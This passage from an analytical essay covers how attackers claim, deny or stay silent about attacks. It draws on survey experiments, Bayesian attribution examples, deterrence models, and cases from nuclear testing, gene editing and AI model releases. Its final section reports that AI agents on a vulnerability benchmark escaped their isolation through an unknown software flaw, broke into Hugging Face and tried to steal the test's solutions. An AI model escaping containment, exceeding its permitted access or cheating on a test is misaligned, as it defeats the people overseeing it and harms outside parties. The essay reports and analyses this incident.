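The researchers combined respondents' ratings of their support for condemnation, sanctions, air strikes and war into a scale from 0 to 100. They also estimated how much of the denial's effect came through doubt about who did it, less worry that the United States would look weak if it failed to respond, and a weaker feeling of insult.

| Effect of a denial, in points on the scale | Iran, brief evidence | Qatar, brief evidence | Iran, strong evidence |
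|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 954 | 477 | 492 |
| Total effect on support for retaliation | −14 | −20 | about −3 |
| Part through doubt | −4.4 | −12.1 | −5.3 |
| Part through reputation | −3.0 | −4.7 | −1.7 |
| Part through insult | −1.4 | −2.0 | −0.8 (not significant) |

In the first experiment, average support for an air strike fell by 22 percent and average support for war by 19 percent. A denial from Qatar had a larger effect than one from Iran, probably because Americans distrust Qatar less and so found its denial more plausible. Doubt mattered most in all three experiments. Bloch and McManus also cite an earlier survey experiment by the political scientists Kathryn Hedgecock and Lauren Sukin, in which support for retaliation depended heavily on how certain the government said it was of the attacker's identity.

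The third experiment is the real test of denying the obvious, and its total effect was small and not significant at the usual 5 percent level. Bloch and McManus write that "even a thin veneer of covertness" reduces the risk of escalation. Their results support this when the evidence is the ships' appearance, but only weakly when the evidence is overwhelming.

Surprisingly, doubt reduced support for retaliation about as much in the third experiment as in the first. Some respondents evidently disbelieved even satellite images and intelligence from several governments. The rest of the denial's effect clearly reduced support in the first experiment but slightly increased it in the third. A brazen lie may annoy people who see through it, though the increase was not statistically significant and could be chance. The estimates for the intermediate steps have the same weakness as the estimate for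 anger, because respondents stated their preferred response first. Someone who opposes a war may say afterwards that the evidence was doubtful.

The simple model assumes that a claim doesn't add to the punishment. In the third experiment, which comes closest to comparing a claim with identification by others, a claim raised support for retaliation by only about 3 points out of 100. The assumption therefore seems reasonable for an actor that faces overwhelming evidence, at least as far as public opinion is concerned.

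Neither pair of researchers included a version in which the accused country said nothing. Any difference between reactions to a claim and to a denial could arise because the denial calms people, because the claim angers them, or both. The experiments therefore can't show whether an attacker would do better to deny an attack or stay silent.

### Denial compared with silence

*We have nothing to do with it*, published in *Political Psychology*, reports an experiment on how people react when an armed group claims an attack, denies it or stays silent. A national sample of 1,616 US adults read about an invented attack that the government attributed to the group. Denials made respondents see the group as less culpable, lowered their trust in the government, and changed their emotional reactions to the violence.

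The effect on trust suggests why a denial might have a larger effect than silence. Once a government has accused a group, a respondent who believes the group's denial has to conclude that the government is mistaken or lying. If the group stays silent, respondents hear only the government's account. Bloch and McManus expect silence to calm people less than a denial does, because the public may take silence as a tacit admission.

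The other experiments fit this expectation. Among people in the target country, silence barely reduced confident attribution in the Sons of Freedom story, while denials made people clearly less certain in all three tanker experiments. However, the stories and survey questions differed, so subtracting one result from another would not reliably show how much more a denial achieves than silence. Onlookers might also react differently, since silence alone made many of them unsure.

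All these experiments also measure the reaction within minutes, so they can't show how people react if investigators later prove a denial false. If the public would punish an exposed lie severely, a cautious attacker might prefer silence, even though a denial works better at first.

### Proxies and cyberattacks

States can also make an attack deniable without saying anything, by having a proxy (an armed group they sponsor) carry it out or by using methods that are hard to trace. In *Do Proxies Provide Plausible Deniability?*, Williamson (2023) ran experiments in three surveys about invented attacks by Chinese, Russian and Iranian actors. Using a proxy reduced the blame Americans placed on the sponsoring state. But Williamson's respondents wanted to use force against proxies just as much as against their sponsors, according to *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (Sukin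 and Hedgecock, 2026).

Sukin and Hedgecock surveyed 735 cadets at West Point, the US Army's military academy. The cadets read about an attacker who had crossed into Somalia and caused 12 casualties, four of them US soldiers and eight Somali civilians. The attacker was the Iranian army, insurgents sponsored by Iran, or insurgents with no known sponsor, and the attack was either armed or a cyberattack. Cadets then chose a response from a list that ran from doing nothing to an armed strike on a state. Nobody in the story claimed or denied the attack, so the experiment measures reactions to deniable methods but not to denials themselves.

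The researchers counted a response as escalation if it moved from cyber to armed force, or from a proxy to the state behind it. By this measure, 40.7 percent of cadets escalated after a cyberattack, compared with 5.0 percent after an armed attack. Similarly, 27.5 percent escalated after an attack by insurgents, compared with 13.5 percent after an attack by the Iranian army.

Part of this difference comes from how the study counted escalation. An armed strike on Iran was the most severe response on the list, so a cadet who read about an armed attack by the Iranian army could not escalate. Sukin and Hedgecock recognize the problem and compare the cadets' answers with random choices from the list, which shows that the list does not fully explain the pattern. If cadets had picked at random after a cyberattack by Iranian-sponsored insurgents, 43 percent would have escalated, but 54 percent did.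 After an armed attack by the same insurgents, random choice would have led 29 percent to escalate, but only 9 percent did.

The experiment may still not show that cyberattacks provoke people to escalate. The casualties were the same in every version, so a cadet who answered a cyberattack with armed force may have been trying to match the harm. The researchers counted this as escalation because it crossed from one kind of weapon to another. Overall willingness to use armed or cyber force was about 10 points higher when the attackers were insurgents with no known sponsor, and the other differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

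The evidence is clearer that deniable attacks draw milder responses. Among cadets who read that the Iranian army had carried out the attack, 27 percent chose an armed strike on Iran. Among those who read that insurgents with known ties to Iran were responsible, only 7 percent chose one, even though 71 percent thought the ties were strong. When no sponsor was known, 72 percent wanted to strike the insurgents and 8 percent wanted to strike the state they suspected of backing them.

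The cadets' explanations suggest that they held back mainly for reasons other than not knowing who sponsored the attack. Many wanted to deter further attacks without starting a larger war. A few worried about how a response would look. One wrote that the United States might not be able to prove the link to Iran and would seem to be in the wrong if it attacked. Sukin and Hedgecock also find that the milder responses result mostly from a preference for responding in kind. Cadets tended to answer cyberattacks with cyberattacks and attacks by insurgents with attacks on insurgents.

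### Why the results on escalation differ

Some of the apparent disagreement disappears once one asks whom the respondents want to punish.

| Study | What varied | Effect on retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| Pischedda and Cheon | Russia denied or claimed an explosion | No significant difference |
| Bloch and McManus, brief evidence | Iran or Qatar denied or claimed sinking ships | Denial clearly reduced support |
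| Bloch and McManus, strong evidence | Iran denied or claimed sinking ships | Small reduction, of doubtful significance |
| Williamson | A proxy or its sponsoring state attacked | As much support for force against the proxy; less blame for the sponsor |
| Sukin and Hedgecock | Type of attacker and of attack | More escalation by their measure; far fewer armed strikes on Iran |

In both studies of proxies, deniability helped the sponsor. Respondents were willing to strike the group that carried out the attack but were more lenient towards the state behind it. A state may therefore find a proxy useful even if retaliation is certain, because the proxy suffers most of it.

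Pischedda and Cheon's result is harder to reconcile with Bloch and McManus's. Pischedda and Cheon's sample was large enough that they would probably have detected an effect as big as the one in the first tanker experiment. Both studies asked about air strikes and war, so the questions don't explain the difference. The strength of the evidence doesn't either, since the Polish story left more room for doubt, which should have made a denial more effective.

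A more likely explanation is that Russia has nuclear weapons. Many Americans may oppose attacking Russian forces whatever Russia says, which would leave little support for a denial to reduce. Bloch and McManus expect denials to matter less when the attacker is stronger. Putin's public warning could also have mattered, because an attack that follows an open threat still looks like a challenge even if the attacker denies it. The base was also in Poland, so US respondents were partly onlookers and had less reason to feel insulted.

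None of these explanations has direct support, because the studies differ in all of these respects at once. An experiment could test them by using one story and randomly varying the attacker's nationality and whether the attacker had issued a warning.

### From survey answers to decisions

All the respondents in these experiments were Americans or cadets training to become US officers. Bloch and McManus found no consistent pattern in how the effect of a denial varied with traits such as hawkishness and trust in government, which gives some reason to expect similar results in other countries. But citizens of a weak country may oppose retaliation against a powerful attacker whether or not the attacker admits responsibility.

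Reading about an invented attack also provokes little emotion. Pischedda and colleagues argue that this makes their test demanding, because a real attack would cause far more anger and so more confident attribution. That is plausible for the first days. But a real attack also leads to a long investigation, and leaders may have to answer for striking the wrong party, while a survey respondent loses nothing by accusing the wrong group. After a boat full of explosives rammed the US destroyer *Cole* in Yemen in 2000, the US government suspected al-Qaida, but Presidents Clinton and Bush both decided against retaliating because they lacked proof.

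The researchers argue that public opinion is informative about governments because democratic leaders pay attention to it and because, in other studies, foreign-policy elites reacted to experiments much as the public did. The second reason applies less well to doubt, the most important step in the tanker experiments, because officials see intelligence that the public doesn't. The cadets are closer to real decisions than the other samples, but they too chose from a list with nothing at stake.

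None of these experiments surveyed people who sympathized with the attacker, which is their most important omission for theories of claiming. Bloch and McManus suggest studying the attacker's domestic audience. Until somebody does, the experiments provide much more evidence about how claiming an attack hurts the attacker than about how it helps.

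## What a claim or a silence tells an investigator

Respondents in the survey experiments could assume that the claim or denial they read about came from the accused group. An investigator first has to establish whether the group made the statement, and then whether it is true.

### Four lies about attacks

In *Lying About Terrorism*, Kearns, Conlon and Young (2014) distinguish four ways groups lie. A group can take credit for somebody else's attack (false claiming), blame a rival for its own attack (a false flag), blame a rival for an attack that the group itself had no part in (the "hot-potato problem"), or stay silent about its own attack (a lie of omission). The researchers argue that each lie can help a group get what it wants, so a rational group need not claim its attacks truthfully.

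A false claim can make a group's threats more believable. According to American University, groups make false claims to convince their enemies that they are dangerous, sometimes because they lack the power they want to display. They also do it to stop a rival from showing its strength. A false claim lets a group appear as strong as a true one would, without the expense and danger of an attack.

A false flag lets an attacker do damage while a rival takes the blame. It works best if people already suspect the rival of similar attacks. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) gives the example of the cyberattack on the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang. US authorities say that the Russian military agency GRU carried it out using North Korean internet addresses. North Korea was easy to blame because it was already the main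 suspect in the Sony hack and other operations. Nobody knows how common false flags are, because databases record a successful one as the rival's attack.

In the hot-potato case, the accuser did not carry out the attack but may still be a suspect. Accusing a rival can divert suspicion and damage the rival's reputation. The accusation is a lie only if the accuser knows the rival is innocent or claims knowledge it doesn't have. With a lie of omission, the group that carried out the attack avoids punishment and backlash for as long as nobody identifies it as the attacker.

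The four lies leave out some important cases. A guilty group can deny an attack without accusing anyone, as ETA did after killing the taxi driver. An attacker can also take credit under an invented name. After the 2016 hack of the US Democratic National Committee, suspicion first fell on a lone Romanian hacker called Guccifer 2.0. US authorities later concluded that Guccifer 2.0 was a disguise for Russian security agencies.

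### How investigators check a claim

The most useful evidence that someone claiming an attack took part in it is a detail the news has not reported, such as how the bomb was built or where the attackers cut a fence. The Berlin police relied on such details when they judged the Volcano Group letter credible. But knowledge of the attack doesn't show that the writers are who they say they are. The people behind Guccifer 2.0 could have answered any question about the hack correctly even though they were using a false name.

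Other checks test whether the message came from the group. During the conflict in Northern Ireland, the Provisional IRA gave recognized code words when it phoned in bomb warnings, so that police and newspapers could tell its calls from hoaxes. An established channel, such as the Islamic State's news agency Amaq, also helps identify the source. These checks have the opposite weakness, because a group can use its own code word or news agency to claim an attack it had nothing to do with. The Islamic State did issue the Las Vegas claim, for example, but the claim was almost certainly false. A claim is therefore most convincing when it passes both kinds of check.

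Timing can help with either question. A caller who describes a bomb before it explodes must have some connection with the attack. Once the explosion is in the news, anyone can claim it, so a claim made in the first few minutes is stronger evidence than one made days later. But genuine claims can also come late. Al-Qaida's branch in Yemen waited about two days before claiming the 2015 attack on the French magazine Charlie Hebdo. The National Interest suggests that leaders may not have known an attack was coming, or that communications may have been slow. If Abrahms and Conrad are right about how often subordinates act alone, late claims should be fairly common even among honest groups.

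Investigators also ask whether a claim makes sense for the group. Collison (2016) reposted an article about a claim, apparently from separatists in China, that observers dismissed immediately. The claim gave few specifics, did not fit what separatists there wanted, and went to a wide audience that included people who had never heard of the group. According to the article, the claim's real purpose may have been to increase ethnic tension. The dismissal seems reasonable given all these problems, but obscurity alone would be a poor reason to reject a claim, because new groups are also little known and claim more of their attacks than established ones.

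These checks are often inconclusive, which helps explain why investigators could confirm only half of the claims in Wright's figures. The unconfirmed claims may still be true. Many attacks are small, and the police may never have had the time or evidence to check who carried them out.

### Whether false claims are hard to make credible

Aaron Hoffman thinks claims are a good way for a group to identify itself. As The National Interest explains his argument, supporters easily understand a claim, and making one takes fewer resources than maintaining a distinctive bomb design, which may require special parts or people. The real attacker can also have a statement ready before the attack, while a pretender has to wait for the news and then avoid contradicting facts it hasn't learned. Small Wars Journal concludes that timely claims are hard to fake convincingly.

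Groups quite often claim attacks they did not carry out. In the data that Abrahms and Conrad used, 74 of 665 claimed attacks (about 11 percent) had competing claims. Unless the groups had attacked together, at least one claim in each of these cases was false. The true share of attacks with a false claim could be higher, because a false claim has no competitor when the real attacker stays silent.

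This is evidence that false claims are common, not that people believe them. Hoffman could reply that rivals often make false claims and that supporters mostly don't believe them. But Small Wars Journal also reports that media outlets and policymakers often take claims seriously whether or not they are accurate. Real attackers have probably also lost some of their head start over groups that make false claims. Amaq's false claim for the Las Vegas shooting came within hours, sooner than the genuine claim by al-Qaida's Yemeni branch for the attack on Charlie Hebdo. An investigator who treated speed as a sign of truth would have got both cases wrong.

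Hoffman's argument seems strongest when the real attacker wants credit, because the attacker can rebut a false claim with details that the pretender lacks. It is weaker when the attack embarrasses the attacker. A group that bombed a market and regrets it may be glad to see someone else take the blame. Fewer groups will want credit for such an attack, but one that falsely claims it probably won't be contradicted.

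### An invented example with three suspects

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine a claim or a silence with what the investigator already believed. For each suspect, the investigator multiplies the initial probability of guilt by the chance of seeing this evidence if that suspect did it. Dividing each product by their total gives the new probabilities:

**P(A guilty | silence) = P(A guilty) × P(silence | A guilty) ÷ P(silence)**

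The suspects and all the numbers below are invented. One of three groups, A, B or C, has carried out an attack, and nobody has claimed it.

| Suspect | Initial probability | Claims its own attacks | Silent about its own attacks | Product | Probability after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 90% | 10% | 0.05 | 11% |
| B | 30% | 30% | 70% | 0.21 | 48% |
| C | 20% | 10% | 90% | 0.18 | 41% |

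A was the main suspect and is now the least likely of the three, only because it usually claims its attacks and did not claim this one. The silence is much weaker evidence for choosing between B and C, since both are usually silent.

Now suppose that A claims the attack. The chance of this is 90 percent if A is guilty and, we assume, 5 percent if B or C is. Multiplying by the prior probabilities gives 0.45 for A's guilt and 0.025 for its innocence, so the probability that A did it rises to about 95 percent. If B also claims the attack, and is equally prone to false claims, the probability that A did it falls to about 82 percent.

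The conclusion from silence depends heavily on A's claim rate, which databases probably overstate because they identify many attackers through their claims.

| A's true claim rate | A after silence | B after silence | C after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 11% | 48% | 41% |
| 70% | 28% | 39% | 33% |
| 50% | 39% | 33% | 28% |
| 30% | 47% | 28% | 24% |

If A really claims only half of its attacks, it is still the main suspect when it stays silent. An investigator who used the recorded rate of 90 percent would have turned to B and C too soon. The same bias affects B and C, but correcting it makes less difference for them. If the true claim rates for A, B and C are 50, 15 and 5 percent, A and B are almost equally likely to be responsible, at 36 and 37 percent.

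This error has less effect on the conclusion from a claim. If A claims 50 percent of its attacks instead of 90 percent, a claim from A still raises the probability that A was responsible to 91 percent. How often A falsely claims attacks matters more.

| Chance that A claims an attack by B or C | Probability that A is guilty after it claims |
|---|---|
| 5% | 95% |
| 20% | 82% |
| 50% | 64% |
| 90% | 50% |

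In the last row, A claims other groups' attacks as often as its own, so its claim gives the investigator no evidence about whether A carried out the attack. The chance of a false claim also varies between attacks. A group looking for prestige will falsely claim a spectacular attack rather than a pipe bomb, so its claims to the most spectacular attacks deserve the most doubt.

Real claim rates differ enough for silence to be informative. In recent figures from Small Wars Journal, the Baloch Liberation Front left 4.9 percent of its attacks unclaimed, and the Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan and Pakistan left 48.8 percent. If these figures are taken at face value, silence after an attack in Pakistan is ten times as likely if the Islamic State did it as if the Baloch Liberation Front did. The earlier correction for Pakistan, which is based on an assumption of about five unclaimed attacks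 for each one on record, reduces the ratio to about four. That correction comes from older data, so four is only a rough figure, but a ratio of that size would still be a substantial clue.

An investigator should also consider how often a group claims the kind of attack in question. The Taliban claimed attacks on civilians less often than attacks on soldiers and officials, so its silence after a market bombing is weaker evidence that it was not involved than its silence after an ambush of soldiers.

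The three-suspect example assumes that A, B or C carried out the attack. Suppose instead that there is initially a 10 percent chance that the attacker was an unknown individual who never claims attacks, and that A, B and C share the other 90 percent in the same proportions as before. If no one claims the attack, the probability that the individual did it doubles to about 20 percent. An investigator who considers only groups with a known record will miss this possibility.

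Silence is only one piece of evidence. In the original example, suppose the bomb's design is four times as likely if A built it as if B or C did. The probability that A was responsible then rises from 11 percent back up to 34 percent. Such evidence helps explain why so many unclaimed attacks are still attributed to someone. The initial percentages may also be wrong, particularly if the investigator is from the target country and is angry.

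The same rule applies to accusations and denials. If every suspect, guilty or innocent, would blame a rival, an accusation should not change an investigator's estimate of how likely each suspect is to be guilty.

Aaron Hoffman writes that observers often take anonymous attacks as a sign that a group is "closed to efforts at political compromise" (quoted in The National Interest). This inference about motive is weaker than the one about identity, because a group that stays silent for fear of retaliation, for example, may still be willing to negotiate.

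### Deterrence when the attacker is uncertain

Governments want to know who attacked them partly so that they can punish the attacker and deter the next one. Baliga and colleagues model this problem with one defender and several potential attackers. At most one attacker gets an opportunity to attack, and it decides whether to do so. The defender then observes a "signal", which stands for everything it can learn about where a possible attack came from, such as the servers involved and the style of the code.

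The signal is noisy, so the defender may see an attack where there was none, miss a real one, or blame the wrong attacker. In 1998 US officials first blamed Iraq for break-ins into military computer networks and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to originate. The hackers turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

Retaliating against the guilty attacker is worth y to the defender, and retaliating against an innocent one is worth y − 1, which is negative. If the defender thinks an attacker is guilty with probability β, retaliation is worth y − (1 − β) on average. The defender therefore retaliates when:

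**β > 1 − y**

If y is 0.25, the defender must be more than 75 percent sure that a suspect is guilty before it retaliates. In the invented example, it would retaliate against A if A claimed the attack, but if no one did, it would not be sure enough about any suspect. If A claimed more than 30 percent of other groups' attacks, the defender would no longer trust A's claim enough to retaliate.

A potential attacker will strike if the benefit exceeds the increase in its expected punishment. Only the increase counts, because the defender sometimes punishes innocent suspects. If one potential attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less, so the others can attack more safely even if they have no ties to it. Baliga and colleagues conclude that a government can't treat deterring each enemy as a separate problem.

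They also find that better evidence can make deterrence worse. Suppose the United States sometimes retaliates when it detects an attack from North Korean servers, though the signal may be a false alarm. It then discovers a snippet of code that only North Korea uses, which it can find in some attacks but not all. When the snippet is missing, US officials are less confident than before that North Korea attacked, so they retaliate less often. In the paper's numerical example, the chance of retaliation after an attack signal without the snippet falls from two-thirds to one-third, and the chance that North Korea attacks rises from one-quarter to one-third.

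Much like the missing snippet, silence from a group that usually claims its attacks makes the group look innocent. A group known for claiming everything could therefore carry out one embarrassing attack, stay silent, and expect investigators to look elsewhere. If investigators relied on past claim rates, they would give the group a reason to do this, and the rates would no longer be a good guide. An attacker can always choose to say nothing, though, whereas it can't easily control whether investigators find a piece of code.

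The model does not include voluntary claims. An attacker's benefit is the same whether or not anyone learns who it was, so it gains nothing by identifying itself. Baliga and colleagues mention communication between attackers and the defender as a possible extension, but they expect attackers to send only messages that minimize their own risk of retaliation, so a guilty attacker would never confess. A model of claims would have to add a reward for credit, like R in the simple model of the choice. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) includes messages in a similar model, but the defender sends them, to indicate how well it could retaliate.

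If an attacker made a credible claim, β would rise close to 1 for that attacker and fall close to 0 for everyone else, so the defender would be much less likely to punish an innocent party. A group that reliably claimed its attacks would also be harder for others to hide behind, because an unclaimed attack would suggest that someone else was responsible. In the invented example, B's probability rises from 30 to 48 percent after a silence because A usually claims its attacks.

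A false claim protects the real attacker and makes the claimant's later claims less informative. Baliga and colleagues show that deterrence improves if the defender misses an attack entirely, rather than detecting it without being confident enough about who did it to retaliate. By the same reasoning, a false claim that people believe could harm deterrence more than an attack that nobody notices.

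Even a credible claim only removes doubt about who attacked. The model assumes that a defender who knows the attacker is willing and able to retaliate. A real government may know who attacked it but be unable to find them, or may decide against striking a nuclear power. A claim can help a little to find the attacker if the government can trace the message. Retaliation may also not be enough to deter the attacker. In the model, it reduces the attacker's payoff by 1, so an attacker whose benefit is greater than 1 attacks even when retaliation is certain.

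Baliga and colleagues find that a defender that can commit to a policy in advance should generally retaliate more after the most informative signals, and sometimes less after ambiguous ones. A credible claim is about as informative as a signal can be, but their result doesn't justify punishing claimed attacks most severely, because it assumes the attacker can't withhold the signal. If claiming brought extra punishment, attackers would claim less, and the defender would lose some of its best evidence about who had attacked it. The defender would do better to punish an attacker equally whether it learned the attacker's identity from a claim or from its own investigation.

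## Nuclear tests, gene editing and AI models: breaches announced and breaches hidden

In Baliga and colleagues' deterrence model, an attacker gains nothing by identifying itself. That assumption fits a saboteur better than it fits someone who has done something technically difficult. A scientist who secretly edits a human embryo, or an engineer whose model outperforms rival models, gets little recognition unless colleagues learn whose work it was.

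A bombing needs little skill, and the damage is part of the message. A nuclear test, an edited baby or a released AI model demonstrates ability, and the people behind it may hope that nobody gets hurt. They want to impress rivals, colleagues, investors or users, many of whom would be put off by harm. Nuclear tests and gene editing are therefore a better guide than bombings to how AI developers would behave, although the two differ in important ways. For example, a court can imprison a scientist but not a government.

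### North Korea's test and Israel's silence

On 3 October 2006 North Korea's foreign ministry announced that the country would test a nuclear weapon. It tested one six days later in a tunnel at Punggye-ri. The state news agency reported a success the same day and said the test had relied entirely on North Korean knowledge and technology.

Governments disagree about whether the test broke the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids all but five of its members to acquire nuclear weapons. North Korea had announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003, but some governments don't accept that the withdrawal was valid. The test did break a political commitment North Korea had made in September 2005 to give up its nuclear weapons. Its later tests were clearer breaches, because the UN Security Council had responded to the first one with Resolution 1718, which prohibited any more.

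Seismometers would have detected the explosion anyway, so North Korea had little to gain from silence. US intelligence later estimated the yield at less than one kiloton, while North Korea had reportedly told China to expect about four. Conventional explosives could have produced a blast that small, and US officials confirmed that it was nuclear only after analysing radioactive debris in air samples. Without the announcement, North Korea might have been suspected of bluffing that week. But announcing the test in advance also meant that everyone could see it had partly failed.

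Resolution 1718 restricted trade in heavy weapons and luxury goods, among other things. Four months later North Korea agreed to shut its main reactor in return for fuel oil and further talks. The nuclear test may have improved its bargaining position, but the other governments had already offered energy aid in 2005, so the deal is weak evidence that it did.

Israel has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the treaty does not bar it from having nuclear weapons. It still neither confirms nor denies having them. Since the 1960s its leaders have said that Israel will not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons into the Middle East. In 1968 its ambassador in Washington, Yitzhak Rabin, told US officials that a weapon nobody had tested or advertised would not count as "introduced". Declassified US documents suggest that President Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir agreed informally in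 1969 that the United States would tolerate the programme as long as Israel neither tested nor declared a weapon.

Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at the Dimona reactor, made the most detailed disclosure in 1986, when he gave the Sunday Times photographs and a description of Israel's nuclear programme. Israeli agents abducted him, and an Israeli court sentenced him to 18 years in prison. The government still did not confirm his account.

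In the simple model of the choice, Israel gets almost full credit without claiming (g close to 1). Its enemies already believe it has the bomb, so a declaration would add very little deterrence. Declaring could also hurt Israel badly, because it would embarrass the United States and put pressure on neighbouring governments to build their own weapons. North Korea was in the opposite position in 2006, because many people doubted that it could build a working bomb and it had few friends to embarrass.

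The comparison is flawed because North Korea announced a test, while Israel is silent about an arsenal. A closer parallel may be the flash that a US Vela satellite detected over the far South Atlantic on 22 September 1979, which had the double peak typical of a nuclear explosion. Suspicion fell on Israel and South Africa, both of which had joined the treaty banning tests in the atmosphere. A White House panel concluded that the flash was probably not a nuclear explosion, but many intelligence officials and scientists disagreed. Nobody has claimed it, and if it was a test, whoever carried it out broke a treaty and has avoided confirmed attribution for more than four decades.

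### The edited twins

He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, used the gene-editing tool CRISPR on embryos to try to make children resistant to HIV. Twin girls were born in 2018. Chinese health ministry rules from 2003 prohibited genetic manipulation of embryos for reproduction but carried no specific criminal penalty. There was only a norm internationally. The organizers of a 2015 summit on gene editing had said it would be irresponsible to go ahead before scientists had resolved the safety questions and society had broadly agreed.

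The news came out on 25 November 2018, when MIT Technology Review reported that He's team had been recruiting couples for such a trial. The reporter had found documents in a Chinese clinical trial registry. Within hours, the Associated Press had published a long article based on interviews with He, and he had announced the births in YouTube videos.

He Jiankui was already planning to announce his results, and the press report clearly made him do it sooner. He had recorded the videos, hired an American publicist, talked to the Associated Press and submitted a paper to a journal. He seems to have wanted to wait for the journal. At a conference in Hong Kong three days after the news broke, he apologized that the results had leaked. Robin Lovell-Badge, who moderated the session, told the audience that the slides he had received from He Jiankui beforehand did not mention the babies. Without the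 report, the announcement would probably have come weeks or months later.

His wish for recognition also exposed him. Journals expect clinical trials to appear in a registry, so a scientist who wants credit has to leave documents that a reporter can find. A group that bombs a market doesn't have to leave such documents, because it doesn't need a journal to accept its work.

He Jiankui's university dismissed him, and in December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan (about $430,000) for practising medicine illegally. Two colleagues received shorter sentences. The court found that the three had acted for fame and profit and had forged ethics documents. He therefore hid the experiment from the people who could have stopped it and planned to reveal it once they no longer could. Poznansky and Perkoski would call this clandestine but not covert.

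### Three early AI cases

In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a YouTuber with a doctorate in machine learning, released a language model called GPT-4chan under his own name. He had trained it on several years of posts from 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board, which is notorious for racism. Before announcing it, he had used bots running the model to write roughly 15,000 posts on the same board in one day, without disclosing that the posts were automated.

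Releasing the model broke no law or rule, but the experiment broke 4chan's rule against automated posting. Kilcher gained an audience for his video. Hundreds of researchers signed a letter condemning the deployment, and Hugging Face, where he had published the model, disabled downloads. As in He's case, Kilcher kept the experiment secret only as long as he needed to. The users would have behaved differently if they had known they were arguing with a bot.

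By contrast, the person who leaked Meta's LLaMA model has never been publicly identified. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights to approved researchers under a licence that forbade passing them on. About a week later someone posted a download link on 4chan. Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to get around its approval process. It asked websites to remove copies but could not recall the files. Two US senators later demanded an explanation from the company. The leaker seems to have received no punishment, and no credit beyond a few days of anonymous praise.

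In January 2024 an unknown account posted a model called Miqu on Hugging Face, and it spread through 4chan. Early testers found that it matched or beat the strongest open model from Mistral, a French AI company, on most tests, and on one benchmark it beat every model except GPT-4, according to The Decoder. People soon suspected that Mistral had made it. VentureBeat reports speculation that Mistral had covertly leaked the model, since the company was known for releasing models without fanfare, or that an employee or customer had leaked it without permission.

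On 31 January Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that the leaked model was Mistral's. In a post that Dataconomy (2024) reproduces, he blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". He said the leaked copy was a compressed and watermarked version of an old model that Mistral had built by retraining Meta's Llama 2.

In his post, Mensch claimed the model as Mistral's but attributed the leak to a customer's employee, naming neither the employee nor the customer. The post let Mistral take credit for a model that people admired, deny the rumour that the leak was a stunt, and point out that newer models were better. It also revealed that one of Mistral's early products was built on Meta's Llama 2, but Llama 2's licence generally permitted that, so the admission carried little risk. The upload almost certainly broke the customer's terms of access, and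 what happened to the employee is not public.

### Models without a maker's name

Developers have also released models anonymously with the platform's cooperation. On 11 March 2026 a free model called Hunter Alpha appeared without a developer's name on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to dozens of models through one interface. OpenRouter labelled it a "stealth model". The model's profile listed a trillion parameters and the ability to handle a million tokens of text at once.

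Many people concluded that the mystery model was the Chinese company DeepSeek's next model. Its specifications matched what Chinese media expected. The Standard's *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4* recounts that when Reuters journalists asked the chatbot about itself, it said it was a Chinese model with data up to May 2025, the same cutoff that DeepSeek's chatbot reported. It would not name its developer.

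A week after the model appeared, the electronics company Xiaomi announced that Hunter Alpha was an early test build of its own MiMo-V2-Pro. The head of Xiaomi's model team had worked at DeepSeek. By the time of the announcement, users had put more than a trillion tokens through the model and it had topped OpenRouter's rankings. Xiaomi's shares rose by as much as 5.8 percent on the news, according to Reuters' *Mystery AI Model Was Xiaomi's, Not DeepSeek's* (2026). A month earlier, another model with no named developer, Pony Alpha, had appeared on the same platform, and the Chinese company Zhipu AI acknowledged it after five days as part of its GLM-5 system.

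Neither company broke a rule. Both could collect opinions from people who did not know whose product they were judging. A notice on Hunter Alpha's page told users that the provider logged their prompts and might use them to improve the model. Silence also let each company see how people liked its model before deciding whether to claim it. If Hunter Alpha had been unpopular, Xiaomi might never have mentioned it.

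The guess about DeepSeek also shows the risk of casual attribution. Several Chinese companies were building large models with similar specifications, so the clues, though real, fitted Xiaomi about as well as DeepSeek.

### An attack that OpenAI did not intend

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, thought the agent was sophisticated enough to have come from one of the leading AI companies. Geo News' *OpenAI and Hugging Face team up to fix security flaw* (2026) reports that OpenAI accepted responsibility five days later.

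The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI systems can exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test and tried to isolate the agents from the internet. They found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a server for software packages, used it to get online, and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face reviewed about 17,600 of their actions and concluded that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

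In its technical report, OpenAI calls the agents' actions "unintended" and a byproduct of their attempts to solve the test. Unauthorized access to computers is a crime in most countries, but usually only if somebody meant to gain it, so OpenAI did not necessarily commit an offence when its agents broke into protected systems. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Its AI Models Were Behind Autonomous Cyberattack On Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Delangue accepted that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

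OpenAI had little to gain in prestige from this attack, although its statement did mention its models' "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities". If R is zero in the simple model, claiming is never better than silence. A reason to admit an accident is that people may punish it less if the culprit comes forward. Suppose that coming forward reduces the punishment S by a fraction d. An admission then costs (1 − d)S, silence costs qS on average, and the admission is better when:

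**q > 1 − d**

If coming forward halves the punishment, an actor should admit the accident once the chance of being identified exceeds 50 percent.

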